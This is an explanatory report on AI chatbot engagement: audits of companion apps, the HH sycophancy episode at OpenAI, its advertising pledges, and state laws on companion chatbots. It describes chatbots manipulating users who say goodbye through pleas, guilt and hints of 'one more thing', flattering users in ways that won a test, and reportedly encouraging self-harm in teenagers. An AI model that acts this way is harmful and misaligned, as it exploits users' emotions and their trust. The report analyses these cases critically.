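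Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Chai's low share is evidence against the suspicion that its reward method produced manipulative replies, although the company may have changed its methods since 2023.

The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. It was the only one of the six that sold no premium add-ons. One app is too few to tell whether any of these differences mattered.

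The audit does not show that the other companies intended these replies. Character.AI's users create its characters, so a possessive character may be behaving as its creator wanted. The tactic also applies only when users say goodbye. In three sets of conversations with other chatbots, users said an explicit goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations, though more often in long ones.

To test whether the replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral farewell did.

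The most effective tactic was a hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say. People who received it sent 3.6 more messages on average, compared with 0.23 after a neutral farewell, and the hint added 82 seconds to the conversation. The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement comes from the message counts. It is so large partly because hardly anyone kept chatting after a neutral farewell.

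People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had written again. In three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they answered politely. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

De Freitas and colleagues also looked at how these replies might hurt a company later. They showed 1,137 other people a short exchange on an imaginary app and asked how likely they would be to stop using it.

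| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hint of one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Role-played grabbing of the user's arm | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 42 seconds | 70 |

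Crude tactics would probably drive customers away. People who read about the grabbed arm or the plea were also more inclined to warn others and to think the company deserved a lawsuit. The hint kept people longest and did not measurably worsen their answers to any of these questions. A company that cared only about its reputation would therefore have reason to use hints instead of pleas.

The evidence on whether users quit is weaker than the evidence on time spent. People read one message and then said what they would do, but nobody followed real users to see what they did. A hint that seems harmless once might annoy someone who gets it every night.

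### Replika's reversal

In 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play from its app. Users protested, and according to De Freitas and colleagues, they described something like grief. The company later restored the feature for people who had joined before the change.

Facebook engineers decided against a stronger filter for objectionable posts because they worried it would reduce user sessions. At Replika, the pressure came from users, as it did later when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Users can therefore enforce a promise of restraint by leaving a company that breaks it, but they can also punish a company for keeping its promise.

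Some of the protesting users had paid for a product that the company then changed, and their complaint would be reasonable whatever one thinks of erotic chatbots. But users would also be strongly attached if the company had succeeded in maximizing engagement. An outsider can't tell from the protests alone which has happened.

The partial restoration resembles Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, with users' attachments in place of the houses. Replika lifted its restriction for users who were already attached and kept it for newcomers, who were not attached yet. A developer that plans to restrict a companion will find it easier to do so before users become attached.

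### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI, whose platform lets people create characters and talk to them, restricted its product more severely than any social media company did with its optional limits. By October 2025, a growing number of families had sued Character.AI, alleging that their children had harmed themselves or died by suicide after using the platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025).

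On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would first limit these chats to two hours a day, then lower the limit over the following weeks. It also planned to introduce age checks and to let teenagers make videos, stories and streams with the characters in place of the chats.

There was good reason to go slowly, because losing access to a chatbot can distress a teenager. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* describes a 14-year-old boy in Florida who fell in love with a chatbot and became despondent when his mother took his phone away. After he died, she saw his despondency as a mixture of withdrawal and grief. A bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that the ban itself could put some teenagers at risk and asked the state to issue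 a public warning.

The ban is an unusually precise promise. It removes a whole kind of use on a fixed date, and a journalist could test it by posing as a 15-year-old. However, it depends on the company being able to tell who is 15, which critics doubted from the start. It also doesn't promise less engagement, since a teenager can spend just as long on videos and streams.

Outsiders cannot tell how much usage the company gave up. It was only introducing age checks at that point, so any earlier count of its teenage users would have been a rough estimate.

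There is only indirect evidence on whether the ban has held. In October 2026 a court released more of Kentucky's lawsuit, which alleges that the company's characters encouraged self-harm and starvation, sometimes in conversations with children. But these conversations date from 2025, and Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce the behaviour after the company added safety measures. Neither source shows how many teenagers still get through by passing as adults.

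On October 14, 2026, a coalition of attorneys general told a bankruptcy court that any sale of Character.AI must address child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, puts the number of attorneys general at 40. In their notice, they reserved the right to object to a sale but did not yet oppose one.

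Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy two days earlier. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said that it would close the platform if it found no suitable buyer. In a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it blamed high costs, possible liabilities from lawsuits and dealings with regulators, rather than its own restraint. Losing teenage users probably hurt the business, but the harm alleged in the lawsuits seems to have been expensive too.

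The bankruptcy shows two weaknesses in any company's promise. First, a buyer may not feel bound by what the seller announced on its blog, which is presumably why the states want conditions attached to the sale. Second, a company that expects to go bankrupt has little to fear from a $250 million fine, because it could never pay it. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts Character.AI's debts at more than $50 million.

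### What California and New York require

New York and California began regulating companion chatbots just before Character.AI's ban took effect. New York's first law came into force in November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. New York then passed a stricter law for minors, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026.

| | New York, from November 2025 | California SB 243, from January 2026 | New York, from January 2027 |
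|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder that the chatbot is not human | For all users, at the start and every three hours | For known minors, every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break | No new reminder, but the 2025 law still applies |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Anyone injured by a violation | Attorney general |
| Money at stake | Up to $15,000 a day | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more, plus legal fees | Up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages and any profits from it |

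California also requires a notice for adults if a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. Both states require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. From July 2027, companies must report to California each year how many such referrals they made (the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025)), but not how long anyone used the product.

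The reminders require little of a company. A teenager who chats for two hours and 50 minutes gets no three-hour reminder, whereas Meta must interrupt teenagers after every 15 minutes of continuous use. Knowing that the chatbot is a machine may not help users much either. De Freitas and colleagues told participants they were talking to an AI, and many still answered its pleas politely.

California's law is harder to ignore because injured users can sue without waiting for an official to act. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the 2025 law, as Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* explains. Attorney General Letitia James promised to hold companies accountable (WSHU (2025)), but no enforcement case under the law appears to have become public. At $15,000 a day, penalties for a full year of violations would total at most about $5.5 million, which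 a large developer could treat as a running cost.

An earlier version of SB 243 came much closer to AI developers' promise not to maximize engagement. It would have prohibited reward systems that foster addictive engagement and required regular independent audits, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. An industry coalition led by the trade group TechNet opposed the bill, and the final law includes neither provision.

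The audit requirement came back in September 2026, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed legislation that makes chatbot developers assess risks to children and submit to an independent audit (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). A new law will also limit how long minors can use chatbots and require companies to alert parents to a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported that law, which would also bind its competitors in the state.

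New York's new law regulates the chatbot's behaviour more directly. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists 12 kinds of feature that companies may not offer to minors. A chatbot may not claim to have human emotions or a personal relationship with a child, make emotional appeals, or flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It also may not use personal matters the child mentioned in an earlier session, which rules out most of what makes a companion feel like a friend. The law covers general chatbots as well as companions, with exceptions for uses such as customer service.

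New York law will therefore require whoever buys Character.AI to follow something close to the company's voluntary ban. The penalties are also more serious. 10,000 violations at $25,000 each could cost a company $250 million, and a court can order it to destroy algorithms it trained on unlawfully obtained data. But the law requires companies to check the ages of adults before offering them these features, which raises the same privacy objection as Meta's settlement. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told Levy that several of the categories are broad or undefined, so it is unclear what separates ordinary responsiveness from prohibited behaviour.

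One of the 12 categories mentions engagement by name, prohibiting replies that optimize it in ways that override the chatbot's safety guardrails. A company could maximize engagement without breaching this clause if it didn't override the guardrails. The clause also covers replies, not the A/B tests a company uses to choose which model to release. The ban on emotional appeals should cover a chatbot that begs a child not to leave, but it is much less clear that it would cover one that prolongs the conversation by saying it has one more thing to tell the child.

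## OpenAI's promises and the growth of ChatGPT

New York's new law for minors will cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT as well as companion apps, although OpenAI presents ChatGPT mainly as a tool for getting things done. OpenAI has twice said publicly that it does not aim to increase the time people spend on ChatGPT, first in August 2025 and again in January 2026, when it was about to start selling ads. A few months before the first statement, it released a version of ChatGPT that users had returned to more often in a test, and that version turned out to flatter them.

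### A flattering model wins its test

Since early 2023, OpenAI has tracked how often people use ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalled that some colleagues couldn't see why usage mattered, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team.

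That month, engineers were preparing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. They trained many candidate versions in slightly different ways and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then A/B tested these on some of its users, and a version known internally as HH won. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

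OpenAI also has people try each new model by hand, which it calls a "vibe check". Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. The team set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy, its tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but the company did not require new models to pass a test for it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

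OpenAI released HH anyway. It later said that it had weighed its testers' subjective doubts against good results elsewhere and gone ahead because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model".

The company's account differs from its employees' in two ways. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. This may be compatible with the Slack discussion if that took place outside the formal test. The second difference matters more for a promise about engagement. OpenAI lists usage patterns among the things it looks at in A/B tests, but only the employees have said that people using HH were more likely to return daily. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have released HH if people had liked its replies but hadn't come back more often.

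### The rollback and its limits

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday, April 25, 2025, and users began complaining immediately. When one of them jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said it had potential as a business. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began replacing HH with the previous version, GG, a switch that took about a day.

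OpenAI deserves some credit for withdrawing HH within days, without any regulator asking, even though users had returned to it more often than to the other candidates. But the flattery was easy to notice and mock, and a subtler way of bringing people back might have provoked no complaints.

The rollback also didn't end the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT sycophantic, and GG, released in late March, was one of them. OpenAI went back only as far as GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine of them went to hospital and three died. Cases collected by reporters cannot show how common such crises were or how far the chatbot caused them. Some of the people had used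 ChatGPT for many hours a day. After the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

### Why the model flattered people

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A few days later, it said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

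As a hypothetical example, a model might write two replies to someone with a bad business plan, and training would favour the one with the higher combined score.

| Reply | Main signal | User ratings | Combined, 80% main and 20% ratings | Combined, 50% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Flattering | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.5 |

Each signal's scores are the same in every column. The flattering reply wins in the last column only because user ratings count for more there. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

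OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' preferences from the start, according to excerpts from the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. ChatGPT showed people pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but people liked them. Engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

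According to Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025), the tech writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI was "optimizing for engagement". The public evidence only partly supports this. A thumbs-up measures approval rather than use, and none of these accounts describes OpenAI rewarding the model for longer sessions or return visits, as Chai rewarded its model for longer conversations. The charge applies better to the choice of HH, because return visits were among the results that favoured it.

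HH did not break OpenAI's promise on time spent, because OpenAI had not yet made it. OpenAI responded to HH with a different promise, committing to block a launch over a model's behaviour on testers' judgement alone, even when A/B tests looked good. If OpenAI keeps this promise, it should not release another model like HH. But the company still decides whether its testers' doubts are serious enough to block a launch. OpenAI disclosed that some testers had found HH slightly off, while the more specific objection, that it was too eager to keep people talking, came from employees who spoke to reporters.

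### The August statement and the October goal

On August 4, 2025, OpenAI published a statement that both critics and supporters have since quoted. The company wrote that "instead of measuring success by time spent or clicks", it cared more about whether people left having done what they came for, and that less time in the product was often a sign that ChatGPT had worked. It also said it paid attention to "whether you return daily, weekly, or monthly", because this showed that ChatGPT was "useful enough to come back to".

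In the statement, OpenAI rejects two measures of success and keeps a third. The rejection is fairly weak, because a company could still increase time spent without measuring success by it, and "care more" ranks one goal above others without ruling them out.

Two months later, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four of them told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and wrote that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% before the end of December.

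This goal does not contradict the August statement, because OpenAI could meet it without anyone staying longer. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. If, for illustration, they used it on an average of 3.5 days a week, it would have had 400 million users on a typical day (800 million × 3.5 ÷ 7), and a 5% increase would add 20 million. OpenAI could achieve that by attracting 40 million more weekly users with the same habits, or by persuading existing users to come back on 3.675 days a week instead of 3.5.

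In August OpenAI treated return visits as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. Telling staff to get more people to return by December is different. Once return visits count toward a target, a team can meet it by making the product more useful or by making it more flattering, and the number of daily users won't show which. The HH model had recently done well on return visits for bad reasons.

OpenAI replies that it seeks "healthy engagement". Hannah Wong, a spokeswoman, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company was building ChatGPT to help users thrive and reach their goals. Nearly every consumer company wants more customers, and a 5% target doesn't specify how to gain them. The memo would be strong evidence against OpenAI if it included an instruction to pursue the target at users' expense, but the reported parts contain no such instruction.

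The pressure continued as Google reported that its rival Gemini had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million. In December, Altman issued a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman issues ‘code red’ to bolster ChatGPT’s quality*. Turley wrote publicly that the focus was on making ChatGPT more capable, continuing to grow, and making it feel "even more intuitive and personal". Altman's memo also referred to user signals of the kind that had shaped GPT-4o, though the published excerpts don't show what he wanted done with them.

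### Changes that may have reduced use

Along with its August statement, OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break. During a long session, a box appears with the words "Just checking in" and a question about whether it is a good time to stop. The user can press "Keep chatting" or "This was helpful". The reminders are weak evidence of restraint because they are even easier to dismiss than TikTok's prompt, which requires a passcode, and because OpenAI did not announce how long a session must be to trigger one or how much they reduce use. OpenAI also said it would keep adjusting them so that they "feel natural".

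GPT-5, released the same month, was probably a greater sacrifice for OpenAI. It validated users less than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. Working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found a marked improvement in simulated crises. One weakness they noted was GPT-5's response to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

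Many users disliked the change. Platformer reported a large backlash against OpenAI's decision to cut off access to GPT-4o as soon as it launched GPT-5. Some people said the new model was colder and that they had lost a friend. Turley's complaint in October that the safer version wasn't connecting with users is unflattering to OpenAI in one way, but it also suggests that the company had accepted losing some appeal to users when it made ChatGPT less agreeable.

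After the protests, OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o, much as Replika had restored erotic role-play for its existing users. In mid-October Altman said that the company had reduced the serious mental health risks, so ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Users could choose a personality such as "friendly" or "quirky", and OpenAI planned to allow erotic conversations for adults. Fortune (2026) reported that, when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI took account of people who missed GPT-4o's warmth.

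In February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o despite renewed protests. One user wrote of the model's professions of love, "Only GPT-4o made me feel it." The retirement shows that OpenAI will disappoint some devoted users, since a company determined to keep every attached user would have left the model running. But it doesn't show that OpenAI gave up much use. By then the protesters were a small group, newer models let users turn up the warmth, and dropping an old model also saves a company the work of maintaining it.

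In a smaller but perhaps more telling change, OpenAI worked to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, according to TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says*. Such teasers resemble the hint of one more thing to say, which kept people talking longest in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. A company that did not want to prolong conversations would likely remove them, but so would one whose users found them irritating, and TechRadar described frustrated users who were threatening to leave.

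OpenAI has also published figures that reflect badly on it. After releasing GPT-5, it estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people.

### Five principles for advertising

At the end of 2025, OpenAI earned money from ChatGPT mainly through subscriptions, but most people used the free version, which brought in no revenue directly. With advertising, an extra message from a free user can bring in enough revenue to cover its cost.

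On January 16, 2026, Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, announced that the company would test ads in the United States for adults using the free version of ChatGPT or the $8-a-month ChatGPT Go plan. More expensive plans would remain ad-free. In OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), she set out five principles.

1. Mission alignment: advertising should support OpenAI's mission and make AI more accessible.
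2. Answer independence: ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and they are labelled and kept apart from them.
3. Conversation privacy: advertisers do not see conversations, and OpenAI does not sell them users' data.
4. Choice and control: people can turn off personalization, delete the data used for ads, and choose a version without ads.
5. Long-term value: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." OpenAI also said that it put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

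The sentence on time spent is firmer than the August statement, which said only that OpenAI cared more about something else. But the pledge is narrower, because it no longer mentions clicks and leaves OpenAI free to optimize for return visits, daily users or messages sent. The first ads were to appear at the bottom of answers, so the number of answers matters more to advertising revenue than the number of minutes. Someone who asks ten quick questions creates more places for an ad than someone who spends the same time reading one long reply.

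### From a test to a $1 billion annual rate

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on February 9. According to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matched ads to the topic of a conversation, to past chats and to how the user had responded to earlier ads. Free users could opt out of ads if they accepted fewer messages a day, an unusually explicit trade between avoiding ads and using ChatGPT more.

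In March, OpenAI reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads, but it did not publish the measures or the numbers.

Advertisers at first paid for every thousand times an ad appeared. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) announced that from May they could choose to pay only when someone clicked. OpenAI also opened a website where businesses could buy ads themselves. By late August, most campaigns were billed per click or aimed for a result such as a purchase. This supports OpenAI's case a little. A company paid per view gains whenever people see more ads, whereas one paid per click gains most when people are ready to buy something, so it may earn very little from a lonely person chatting until 2 a.m. However, more conversations still mean more chances of a click.

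On August 31, OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that ChatGPT's ads had reached an annual rate of $1 billion in revenue in less than 200 days. An annual rate scales up revenue from a recent period, so a single month with about $83 million in sales would reach that rate. This is under half a percent of Meta's advertising revenue at its mid-2026 rate. It is also about $1 a year for each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users, although many of them see no ads.

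The amount is small for a company of OpenAI's size but large enough to be tempting. If revenue rose in proportion to use, OpenAI would gain as much from a 5% increase in use as the imaginary firm with $1 billion in advertising revenue. OpenAI also set no penalty for breaking its pledge.

OpenAI has since tried ad formats beyond a line at the foot of an answer. In September it began testing Sponsored Agents, which let someone who clicks an ad start a conversation with a business's own chatbot, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Picture ads followed in October, and OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) presented them as a way to help people explore products. The first test was to show them while ChatGPT generates an image. Schoon's *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026) described this as advertising in the processing time between prompts.

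The two formats have different implications for the pledge. An ad during a wait uses time that the person would have spent anyway, so OpenAI can earn more without lengthening the session, though it does profit when people generate more images. A sponsored conversation adds time by design. That time may be useful to someone choosing between two mortgages, but the pledge doesn't make clear whether a long chat with an advertiser's chatbot would count as time spent in ChatGPT. Writing about an earlier conversational format, The Next Web (2026) warned that an ad in the form of a dialogue imitates what people came to ChatGPT for.

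By October 21, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

### What OpenAI repeats and what it leaves out

OpenAI has mentioned its advertising principles in most of its announcements about ads, but it has not repeated all of them equally often.

| OpenAI's announcement in 2026 | Ads labelled | Answers independent | Conversations private | Users in control | No optimizing for time spent |
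|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 16, principles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| February 9, launch of the test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| March 26, first expansion abroad | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| May 5, payment per click | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| August 31, $1 billion rate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The February post is the most striking because it goes through all five principles by name. Three weeks earlier, the "Long-term value" principle had included the sentence on time spent. In the February post, OpenAI instead wrote under that heading about helping people discover products they would love. The post ended with a list of "What will always remain true", which contained independence, privacy and control.

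*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), a news summary of the announcement of the October ad formats, mentions ad labels, answers that are independent of ads, and safeguards that keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable conversations. It does not mention the time users spend in ChatGPT.

OpenAI did not withdraw the principle by leaving it out of later posts. It wrote in August that its principles still guided it, and it had not published a replacement for the January list. The other principles are also more relevant to people's worries about ads, such as whether a company can pay to change an answer. In June Denise Dresser, OpenAI's revenue chief, came close to restating the missing principle when she said the company was moving "from the attention economy to the intelligence economy", as AdExchanger reported from an advertising festival in Cannes.

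Even so, the omission matters to anyone relying on the pledge. If OpenAI began next year to optimize for time spent, it could still say it had kept the promises in a year of announcements. It could easily and quietly abandon a single sentence in a January post, and Facebook's experience suggests that few people outside the company would notice.

### The case for believing OpenAI

OpenAI's main argument for advertising is that it funds access for people who can't or won't pay. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, said that the mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026). Computing is expensive, and without ads the company might have to give free users a worse model or fewer messages. That would reduce engagement, but it would be worse for someone who uses ChatGPT to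 understand a lab result and can't afford a subscription.

The company also has a reasonable argument that return visits can indicate usefulness. People go back to a good dictionary or doctor. If ChatGPT helped someone write a difficult letter on Monday and they return on Thursday, that is some evidence that the letter turned out well. A developer that ignored return visits altogether would lose one of the few signs of usefulness it can observe without reading conversations.

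OpenAI has also given its advertising system less opportunity to interfere with answers. The software that chooses ads runs separately from the software that writes replies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), and a delay in finding an ad doesn't hold up the answer. This is good evidence for the promise of independent answers, but it has little bearing on how long people spend on ChatGPT, because OpenAI could keep the two systems apart and still release whichever chatbot people used longest.

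### The case for doubt

Some critics doubt that any company could keep such a pledge for long. Reece (2026), a software developer and blogger, wrote on the day of the January announcement that a company making money from ads finds it hard not to optimize for more of them. He hoped that advertising would stay small compared with subscriptions. For now, OpenAI can keep its word more easily than a company that depends on advertising.

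Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI when the test began, made a more specific objection in an essay that DT Next republished. She pointed out that OpenAI's principles rule out optimizing engagement *solely* to earn more from advertising, so the company could pursue engagement for another reason, such as keeping up with Google, and still earn more from ads. She cited reports that OpenAI already optimized for daily active users, and thought its principles might have begun to erode. She also accepted that ads could make powerful AI available to people who don't pay for it.

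Her reading of the daily-user reports goes further than the evidence, since a company can pursue growth without flattery. But her point about motives raises a real difficulty. An outsider who discovered that OpenAI had chosen a model because people used it longer would still have to show why the company wanted longer use. The January post's sentence on time spent avoids this problem because it names a measure and makes no exception for motive. The promise would be better if OpenAI had also explained what "optimize" covers. A narrow definition would rule out only training rewards that include minutes of use, while a broader one would also cover A/B tests, notifications and managers' bonuses.

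Engagement is also hard to measure from outside the company. In the announcements from January to August, OpenAI gave the numbers of users, countries and advertisers, but not minutes per user or messages per session. Outsiders can study some parts of the business without OpenAI's help. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) is a large-scale study of who sees ads on the free and low-cost versions. Such a study can show where ads appear, but not why OpenAI chose one model over another.

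*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, proposes that regulators require independent audits of AI advertising systems and a strict separation between the staff who optimize ads and those who shape the model's behaviour. Separation would help most with keeping answers independent of ads. It would not have stopped HH, which OpenAI released nine months before it introduced ads.

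### What the number of users can show

In April 2025, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. By that autumn, 800 million did. OpenAI wanted a billion by the end of the year but missed the target, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). The Information reported that ChatGPT was still just short of a billion in late July 2026. It passed a billion by the end of August, and OpenAI announced 1.2 billion in October.

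This growth doesn't show that OpenAI broke its pledge. A weekly user total counts someone who asks one question the same as someone who talks to ChatGPT for six hours a day, so it can more than double while the average user spends less time. OpenAI also released better models over this period and sold its cheap subscription in more than 170 countries, either of which would attract new users.

Average time per user would be more informative, but it would not show whether OpenAI had kept its promise either. A 10% rise could come from a model trained to prolong conversations or from people using ChatGPT for longer tasks. If the average fell, OpenAI might have kept its promise, or millions of new and occasional users might have lowered the figure. Proof of a breach would have to come from inside the company, such as a record showing that OpenAI had released a model because it lengthened sessions.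 No such record is public. The closest public evidence is the account of HH, which concerns return visits and predates the promise.

OpenAI has already arranged for outside companies to check some of its claims on advertisers' behalf. In October it said it was developing pilots with DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, which assess whether ads appear in suitable places. Integral Ad Science will evaluate how well OpenAI's safeguards keep ads out of unsuitable conversations, and its chief executive said it would protect users' privacy while doing so. Advertisers will have an independent check on where their ads appear, but users have only OpenAI's word that it does not optimize for the time they spend on ChatGPT.

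## Anthropic's pledge to keep Claude free of advertising

On February 4, 2026, five days before OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, Anthropic announced that its chatbot Claude would remain free of advertising. Users can check for themselves whether Anthropic keeps this promise.

### What Anthropic ruled out

Anthropic ruled out sponsored links next to conversations, answers influenced by advertisers, and product placements that users did not ask for. It gave the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore possible causes such as stress or habits. Ads would also give the developer a reason to want the conversation to end in a sale.

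OpenAI had already promised to keep ads out of ChatGPT's answers, so Anthropic's argument about ads shown separately from answers matters more. Anthropic wrote that even separate ads reward a company for increasing how much time people spend and how often they return, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. Of these two measures, OpenAI's pledge covers only time spent. Anthropic was explaining why it would do without ads, and it did not promise in the same post that it would never train or select Claude to raise either measure.

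The pledge also leaves room for other ways of making money from shopping. Anthropic plans features that let people find, compare and buy products through Claude, as long as the user, not an advertiser, starts the process. Anthropic did not rule out taking a commission from the seller, which would give it an interest in making a sale much like the one in the sleep example. The pledge does not mention ads in the chatbots that other businesses build on Claude.

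Anthropic wrote that if it ever needs to revisit its approach, it will "be transparent about" its reasons. This commits the company to explaining a change but not to announcing it in advance, so it could keep its word by publishing the explanation on the day the first ads appeared.

### Why ads are easier to check than training

A promise about revenue partly concerns events outside the company. Anyone who opened Claude could notice a sponsored link. Paid placements hidden inside answers would be harder to spot, but Anthropic would have to sell them to advertisers, any of whom could disclose them, and include the income in its accounts. It now has to publish those accounts regularly because its shares are publicly traded. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that trading began in November 2026 after a record $81.3 billion offering.

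A promise about training concerns reward signals and test results that stay inside the company. Anthropic's main public statement of this kind is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to flatter people or actively optimize for engagement or reliance. The company wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because they benefit and not because they feel compelled.

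Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude if the person would approve of it on reflection. Someone who needs a working program may be happy never to learn how to write one, while a student of programming would be worse off if Claude did all the exercises. Claude may also give emotional support, but should help the person find other sources of it. Amanda Askell, one of the document's main authors, applied similar reasoning to sycophancy in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), saying it was fine for Claude "to say something that's hard to hear" as a way of caring for the person.

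These instructions address engagement more directly than the pledge about ads. In its online introduction to *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic calls the document the final authority on its vision for Claude and says it aims to keep all other training consistent with it. It also warns that Claude may not always behave as intended and that some models for specialized uses don't fully fit the document. A description of Claude's character doesn't determine how managers choose between two versions after an A/B test or how often the app sends notifications.

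There is little published evidence on whether Claude follows the instructions about engagement. Anthropic says it will use system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, to disclose where Claude's behaviour differs from what it intended, but it writes those reports itself. Outsiders could run De Freitas and colleagues' goodbye test on Claude, although a good result would be evidence only of how Claude responds to goodbyes.

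### Most of Anthropic's revenue rises with use

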